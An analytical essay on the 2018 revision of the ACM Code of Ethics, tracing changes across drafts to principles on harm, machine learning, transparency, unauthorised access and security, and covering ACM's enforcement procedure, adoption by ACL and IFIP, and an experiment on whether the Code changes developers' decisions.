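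The reasoning is sensible, but it applies the wrong version of the rule. ACM tells the team to "minimize unintended harm", as in Draft 3. Under the adopted text, the team must also minimise intended harm, so it has to ask whether it needs to destroy anything at all.

The booklet describes a milder method. In November 2008, the company that connected a real host, McColo, to the internet cut it off, disrupting several of the world's largest botnets (networks of hijacked computers). ACM presents this as historical background and contrasts it with the destructive worm. Under the "all harm" rule, the analysis should have included disconnection, because a team that could get Rogue disconnected would have no excuse for destroying its data.

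The shops also show why it is risky to let much depend on the word "unintended". ACM calls damage to their data "unintentional", but the team knows that the shops share a network with the criminals, so the damage would be foreseen rather than accidental. Since the adopted rule covers all harm, calling the damage unintended wouldn't release the team from its duty to the shops.

On its website, ACM has a version of the story, the *Case Study* on malware disruption, that describes the attack after it has happened. Spam drops significantly and no other host reports damage, but the worm affects all of Rogue's clients and destroys much of the stored data. ACM says only that "a better solution" would have included more precautions. That seems too lenient, because the shops had done nothing wrong and nobody independent of the team had approved the attack.

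### From "self-changing" to "machine learning"

The drafters also had to decide whether to name artificial intelligence (AI) at all. In Draft 2 they declined requests for principles on AI because they thought professionals could derive the right conduct from general principles. For example, they said Principle 2.5, on evaluating systems and their risks, implied that people working in AI should analyse the possible effects of "self-mutating code" in advance.

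The example is less convincing than it looks, because in the same draft the drafters had added a sentence to the guidance for 2.5 in which they asked for "extraordinary care" with the risks of "self-changing systems". Readers could find the duty there without deriving it from a general principle.

In the article on Draft 3, the drafters again said that they had avoided naming particular technologies so that the Code would also cover later ones. But after the last public comment period, they replaced "self-changing systems" with "machine learning systems" in the adopted text.

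The two phrases cover different systems. A self-changing system alters itself while people are using it. Machine learning also includes systems that learn from data once and then stay fixed, such as a program that scores loan applications. Such a program can treat thousands of people unfairly without changing, so the new phrase covers harmful systems that the old one left out. The difference is easy to miss. Xconomy's report on the launch described machine learning as software robots that modify their own actions while they work, which is closer to the old phrase.

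Two members of the executive committee had already argued that software of this kind needs special treatment. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) examines Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it. Within 24 hours, it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages and Microsoft had shut it down.

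Ordinary software stays the same after release, so its developers can usually trace an error to the code and fix it. Miller and colleagues argued that developers of learning software can't rely on this, since the program changes with use and probably nobody on the team fully understands it. They wrote that these developers should expect behaviour they didn't predict, and that people at Microsoft should at least have monitored Tay closely during its first day.

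Tay is good evidence for having a specific rule on systems whose risks are hard to predict. The 1992 code already required "comprehensive and thorough evaluations", and Miller and colleagues cited that duty against Microsoft. But Microsoft said it had tested Tay extensively before release, so a developer could easily have believed that the duty was met. Since Draft 2, Principle 2.5 has followed that requirement with a more useful sentence. Under the adopted wording, a system whose future risks "cannot be reliably predicted" needs frequent reassessment as it evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed".

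### Transparency and social infrastructure

Commenters on Draft 2 also complained that the Code did not address algorithmic transparency, or whether people can find out how an automated system reaches its decisions. The drafters agreed, and in Draft 3 they revised Principle 1.3, on honesty, to say that a professional should be "transparent". They said the Code now addressed technologies that are opaque even to their developers.

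This reads too much into one word. The 1992 code already called for "full disclosure of all pertinent system limitations and problems", which is most of what the new guidance requires. Developers who can't explain their system's decisions should admit it, but Principle 1.3 doesn't require them to build a system they can explain.

The drafters added "capabilities" to the adopted text's list of things to disclose, which helps when a system can do more than its buyers realise. They also limited disclosure to "the appropriate parties". It is unclear whether these include someone refused a loan by a program, although that person has the most use for an explanation. Principle 1.4 offers some help by calling for a way to redress grievances.

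The drafters did better with Principle 3.7, which they introduced in Draft 1 for systems that become part of society's infrastructure. Under this principle, leaders should monitor how much society depends on a system, because their responsibilities are likely to change as more people use it. In Draft 3, the drafters added that leaders should set policies for fair access, including for people who may have been excluded.

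Draft 3 also strengthened the duty to create standards. The first two drafts said there "may be a duty" to develop standards of care where none exist. From Draft 3 onwards, professionals "have a duty to ensure they are developed". A small company can't write standards for a whole industry, but it can help write them or ask a professional body to do so.

Principle 3.7 is general but precise about when it applies. The drafters tied the duty to a system's place in society rather than to how the system works. The principle can therefore cover a payment network, a hospital's booking system and a popular chatbot, and its text doesn't need updating when a new technology arrives.

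### General or specific rules

Gotterbarn and Wolf continued to defend a general code after 2018. In their 2020 talk, they made fun of the growing number of AI ethics codes with the line "Standards are great; Every one should have one". The book chapter *What is Ethical AI?* similarly argues that because AI comes from computing and statistics, people can develop it ethically by following the existing codes of those two fields. A single code is also easier to teach, and a company can't choose the most convenient of several.

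But readers must work out for themselves much of how general principles apply. ACM has supplied some of the detail elsewhere, as the drafters had planned to do through supporting materials. ACM (2022) issued a statement on responsible algorithmic systems through its Technology Policy Office, with help from Task Force members Jeremy Epstein and Lorraine Kisselburgh. The statement's recommendations apply to algorithmic systems whether or not they use AI, so even there ACM did not tie its advice to one technology.

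No assessment from 2025 or 2026 seems to test the Code's clauses against current AI. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It examines the instructions that developers write for AI coding agents, which are programs that write and change software. Human, social and environmental wellbeing was by far the least common ethical principle in these instructions. Where it did appear, the instructions most often concerned the project's own community, such as limits on the work that an agent creates for volunteers.

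One file, for a flight computer used in gliders, included an instruction that the agent avoid anything that would encourage pilots to keep staring at the screen. A general professional code can prompt developers to ask whom their software might hurt, though it can't and shouldn't include rules that specific. Instructions like the one for gliders are rare, which suggests that many developers still need the prompt.

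Principle 2.5 calls for "extraordinary care" with the risks of machine learning, but machine learning is now in spam filters and phone cameras as well as in systems that make medical decisions, and nobody can give that much care to all of it. The principle's sentence about unpredictable risks is better targeted. It covers a coding agent whose model stays fixed but which behaves unexpectedly when a developer gives it new tools, but not the spam filter. If ACM revises the principle, it should ask for extraordinary care where risks are severe or hard to predict, and keep machine learning only as an example.

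## The last changes, Council approval and putting the Code to use

The drafters went on revising the Code after the last public comment period closed on 10 February 2018, and the ACM Council adopted the result on 22 June. The Council had adopted a policy against harassment the day before, according to ACM (2018), so it probably dealt with both documents at the same meeting. ACM's booklet gives only the date the Code was adopted, and ACM does not seem to have published a fourth draft, minutes of the meeting or a count of the votes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone voted against the Code, or whether Council members knew how much had changed since Draft 3.

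### Changes after Draft 3

Besides making late changes to the principles on harm and discrimination, the drafters substantially rewrote Principles 2.6, 2.8, 2.9 and 3.6.

The new version of 2.8, on access to other people's systems, carries the most risk. From 1992 until Draft 3, professionals were to use computing resources "only when authorized to do so". The adopted heading adds "or when compelled by the public good". Since Draft 1, an "overriding concern for the public good" had already excused people from getting approval before they used system resources. The adopted version also adds an exception to the sentence against accessing another person's system without permission, which previously had none.

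The adopted guidance is also looser than its heading. It allows access if a professional has "a compelling belief that it is consistent with the public good", but an action can be consistent with the public good without being compelled by it. A student who sincerely believes that probing a hospital's defences will help its patients could claim to meet that test, even if the hospital has to shut down its systems to find out who broke in.

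The drafters did add a useful limit by saying that a system being open to anyone doesn't by itself imply authorisation. Someone who finds an unprotected database can't treat the missing password as permission to read it. In the booklet's case about the criminal web host, ACM also requires that other approaches have failed first, a condition that belongs in the principle itself.

Principle 2.6 became shorter. In 1992 it was a duty to honour contracts and assigned responsibilities, and from Draft 1 it also covered whether a professional was qualified for the work. The adopted heading is "Perform work only in areas of competence". Read alone, it would stop a programmer from accepting a project in an unfamiliar language and learning it on the job. The guidance still allows this if the employer or client knows about the gap and agrees to wait, but people who read only the headings will miss that.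 The drafters also improved the guidance by requiring professionals to disclose skill gaps they discover during the work. The duty to honour commitments remains, as one short sentence under Principle 1.3, on honesty.

The drafters added Principle 2.9, on security, in Draft 3. Before that, in the Communications of the ACM article on Draft 2, they had called specific guidance on cybersecurity beyond the scope of a general code. The Draft 3 version was short and mostly asked for secure systems with usable protections. In the adopted text, the drafters extended it to cover what happens after release, including monitoring, patching, vulnerability reporting and telling people about data breaches.

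They also added that where misuse or harm is "predictable or unavoidable", the best option may be not to implement the system. This is one of the strongest ideas in the Code, and the end of a principle on security is an odd place for it. The wording is also too broad, since it covers even email, whose misuse is predictable, and "serious and unavoidable" would have been a better test.

The drafters introduced Principle 3.6 in Draft 3 because companies sometimes have to end support for software that people still need. They noted in *ACM Code of Ethics* that many of those users live in poorer places. The adopted version also covers updates, interface changes and the removal of features. Users should now hear about the risks "long before support ends" rather than when it ends, as in Draft 3. Draft 3 had also told users to keep checking whether their systems were still viable, although a professional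 code can't bind users. The drafters instead gave professionals the job of helping users check.

A smaller change was to principle 3.4. Draft 3 made it unethical to design processes that even "inadvertently" violated the Code's principles. The adopted version replaced "inadvertently" with "negligently", so people are no longer at fault for what they couldn't have foreseen. Another small change, to principle 1.7, lets professionals take any confidential information to the appropriate authorities if it is evidence of a violation of the law, an organisation's rules or the Code. Draft 3 had spelled out that exception only for user data, so an engineer who found an illegal scheme in a confidential business plan would have had to rely on other principles to justify reporting it.

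Most of these changes didn't need another round of public comment. Hardly anyone would have objected to earlier warnings about the end of support, for example. The change to Principle 2.8 did need one, because it affects people who own systems as well as people who test them, and a commenter would probably have noticed that the heading and the guidance set different tests. The drafters had published an article explaining each draft, but they don't seem to have published one on the final changes, so anyone interpreting 2.8 has to guess why they wrote it that way.

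### From 24 statements to 25

The drafters neither added nor removed principles after Draft 3. The table shows how the total went from 24 in 1992 to 25 in the current Code. It uses 1992 numbers for the statements that disappeared and current numbers for the new ones.

| Change from the 1992 code | First appeared in | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Merged: property rights (1.5) and credit for intellectual property (1.6) | Draft 1 | −1 |
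| Dropped: establishing users' needs and validating the system against requirements (3.4) | Draft 1 | −1 |
| Added: the public good as a central concern (3.1) | Draft 1 | +1 |
| Added: systems that become part of society's infrastructure (3.7) | Draft 1 | +1 |
| Merged: rules on using an organisation's computers (3.3) and policies protecting dignity (3.5) | Draft 3 | −1 |
| Added: robust and usable security (2.9) | Draft 3 | +1 |
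| Added: care in modifying or retiring systems (3.6) | Draft 3 | +1 |

The dropped imperative deserved more discussion. ACM's 1992 code required leaders to make sure that people affected by a system "have their needs clearly articulated" during its design. *Making a Positive Impact* announced the two additions in Draft 1 but did not mention this removal. The clause on the public good replaced the imperative as 3.4. The old duty was more concrete, because a leader can consider the public good without asking any member of the public. Principle 2.4 now calls for stakeholder review, but only "whenever appropriate".

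### How ACM enforces the Code

The 1992 code's only penalty was expulsion for "gross misconduct". In Drafts 1 and 2, the drafters removed the reference to gross misconduct without adding a milder penalty, so the wording would have allowed ACM to expel a member for any violation. They corrected this in Draft 3 by describing a range of remedial action "up to and including termination" of membership.

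ACM had been revising enforcement alongside the text from early on, as the subtitle of *All hands on deck for ACM Ethics* (Brinkman, Gotterbarn and colleagues, 2016) indicates: "updating the Code, revising enforcement, promoting integrity". The drafters kept the enforcement procedure out of the Code because anyone in computing can use the Code, while ACM can discipline only its own members. Principle 4.2 of the adopted Code instead refers to a separate enforcement policy.

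That was sensible, since a code of ethics is a poor place for filing deadlines. But it also means that ACM can change the penalties without reopening the Code that members agreed to. The enforcement policy should at least carry a history of its amendments, and the version online in August 2022 had none. In that version, ACM set out the following steps:

1. Someone submits a complaint, normally within 180 days, and identifies the part of the Code that a member allegedly violated. The chair of COPE can also start a case.
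2. The chair decides whether to pursue it, and ordinarily rejects complaints that contain too few facts or appear to be in bad faith.
3. ACM can offer remediation at any point. If the member accepts, the matter normally ends there and stays confidential.
4. Otherwise, people chosen by ACM's chief executive may interview those involved and review documents. They then make a written recommendation, ideally within six months.
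5. The chair consults the chief executive, decides whether the member violated the Code, and recommends a sanction if so.
6. A member who disagrees can have a hearing before the Council. The chair may instead offer a panel of three Council members chosen at random.
7. The Council votes by secret ballot on whether a violation more likely than not occurred and whether it justifies action, and then on the sanction.
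8. The member has 30 days to appeal to ACM's president, whose decision is final.

The possible sanctions include a letter of admonishment, counselling, community service, suspension and expulsion. ACM can also bar someone from its conferences, publications or volunteer work.

The full Council can act only if three-quarters of all its members agree. On the seventeen-member Council listed in the 2018 booklet, that would take twelve or thirteen votes, depending on whether the president, who doesn't vote, counts towards the total. A panel hearing is quicker but needs only two votes out of three, so an accused member who expects a close decision would be unwise to accept one.

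The person who complained cannot appeal, even if the chair rejects the complaint at the start. The chair and the chief executive can also decline a case if another organisation has a more substantial interest in it or if it is already before a court. This is reasonable for a society with few investigators, but it probably excludes many of the disputes the Code's principles cover, because a harmful product usually involves an employer and sometimes a lawsuit.

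A 2023 article in Communications of the ACM reported that ACM had received five to ten complaints a year under the Code since 2018, of which two to five were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. The total is at most about one complaint a year for every 10,000 members. ACM also received 10 to 15 harassment complaints a year under a separate policy, and its committee on publication ethics and plagiarism received about 100. Members may not know that they can complain under the Code, or may expect nothing to happen if they do, so the low figure doesn't show that they behave well.

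In June 2021, the Council formed a committee to consider whether ACM should reveal more about people who violate its policies. Under the committee's draft, ACM would share the names of serious offenders with leaders of affected communities and could tell an offender's employer. Members could comment on the draft until 9 April 2023. A law firm warned that the risk of a defamation claim was "significant".

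The draft also called for ACM to publish totals of complaints by category and outcome. ACM should do that whatever it decides about names. If it also published how many complaints cited each principle, the next drafters would know which parts of the Code people use.

### The launch and the teaching materials

ACM announced the Code on 17 July 2018. Before the launch, its headquarters asked members to share the text under the hashtag #IReadTheCode and planned question sessions on Reddit and Twitter, according to a message reprinted in ACM SIGAI's *ACM Code of Ethics and USACM's New Name*. In its launch notice, ACM (2018) said that technology companies around the world had adopted its code of ethics, but did not name any. It also called the revision "transparent", which is fair for the three drafts but not for the four months after them.

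The booklet followed at the end of August. In its introduction, Gotterbarn and Wolf describe an app that enlarges the text of a book for people with poor eyesight but gives its instructions in tiny type. The app meets its technical requirement but fails the people who need it. The example is better than most of the longer cases because any programmer could easily make the same mistake.

For harder problems, the booklet offers a four-step method called CARE. Readers *consider* who is affected and how, *analyze* which rights, facts and principles are relevant, *review* what actions were possible, and *evaluate* whether the decision was justified. Starting with the people affected is a good idea because it makes it harder to pick a convenient principle first. But most of the questions are in the past tense, such as which actions "could have changed the outcomes", so they suit a class discussing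 a finished case better than an engineer who still has to decide what to do.

In 2016 the drafters warned that a code which "languishes on an unvisited website" has little influence. Engineers with a current problem can write to "Ask an Ethicist", a column where COPE answers selected questions. The column is part of the Integrity Project, a set of resources that ACM began alongside the revision.

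Gotterbarn told Xconomy that ACM now wanted to talk with people and companies about their decisions and help them repair any harm. ACM investigates few complaints, so advice and teaching will probably reach far more people than discipline.

### Adoption elsewhere and current status

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology, has adopted the Code with small changes. ACL reads "ACM member" as "ACL member" and has reworded 4.2 so that its members should consider reporting violations to ACL rather than ACM.

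ACL also specified the version of 22 June 2018, so later amendments by ACM would not automatically apply to ACL. This has made no difference so far, because the 2018 text was still ACM's current code in April 2026, and ACM doesn't appear to have amended it or opened a new revision since.

The Code has had its widest influence through the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), whose members are national computing societies. IFIP's General Assembly adopted a code on 24 September 2020, completing a project begun in 1988, as Kreps (2021) recounts in *IFIP Code of Ethics*. The drafters started from ACM's Code and spent two years on consultation and review, according to *IFIP Launches Global Code of Ethics for ICT Sector*, from CIPS, the Canadian society. The first three sections have seven, nine and seven principles, according to CEPIS's *IFIP publishes Code of Ethics*. These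 are the same numbers as in ACM's Code. Gotterbarn co-edited the published version, *IFIP Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (Kreps, de Roche and colleagues, 2021).

A note in ACM's 1992 code says that the section on leadership draws extensively on a draft IFIP code. Some of the text that IFIP later took from ACM may therefore have come from IFIP's own draft.

South Africa's institute for IT professionals then adapted the IFIP code. IITPSA (2021) calls its version "prescriptive" and warns that members could face sanctions for breaching any of its conditions. ACM's drafters had preferred "should" to "must" because principles can conflict. A society that punishes every breach needs a way to excuse members who break one principle to follow another.

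### Does the Code change decisions?

Other societies respect the Code enough to adopt it, but that doesn't show that it changes how programmers act. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it does with 63 students and 105 professional developers in the United States. The students came from a third-year software engineering course. A survey company recruited the professionals, who had at least five years' experience.

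Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told 90 of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the other 78 that it rested on the ACM Code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios on topics such as collecting user data, code quality and honesty with customers. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

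The Code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or for professionals. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), the university where the researchers worked, that they "were unable to find any effect". In one scenario, based on Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the Code were willing to write software that evades a test, as were 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

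This suggests that handing out the Code won't be enough. But the experiment is weaker evidence against the Code itself, partly because the students saw Draft 2, since the final text wasn't ready, while the professionals saw the 2018 Code. The researchers also didn't track whether the professionals opened the full text. Many participants may never have read the guidance, which contains much of what the drafters argued about for two years.

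The sample was also small, with about fifty professionals in each group. In a scenario that divided people evenly, the study was likely to detect only a gap of more than 25 percentage points between the groups. In the scenario on the responsibility to report problems, 71% of the professionals with the Code chose one answer, compared with 59% of those without it. The study can't show whether that gap was chance or a modest real effect. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared the Code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with nothing.

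McNamara and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured what people said they would do, not what they did. The experiment also didn't test slower effects, such as those of taking a course built on the Code or being able to show a manager which principle a request would violate. Several earlier studies in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, but others, including the one this experiment replicated, found no effect.

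More encouragingly, none of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more likely to be willing. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that reviews software research, suggested from this that news stories might teach ethics better than a code does. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't choose at random who knew the story. Students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, or may have recognised the scenario as a test.

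A better experiment would give one group of developers the full Code, a second group an account of a real scandal, and a third group both. Each group would need several hundred people. ACM has enough members to run it, and could make its case studies more useful if it knew whether cases about invented companies teach as well as cases about real ones.
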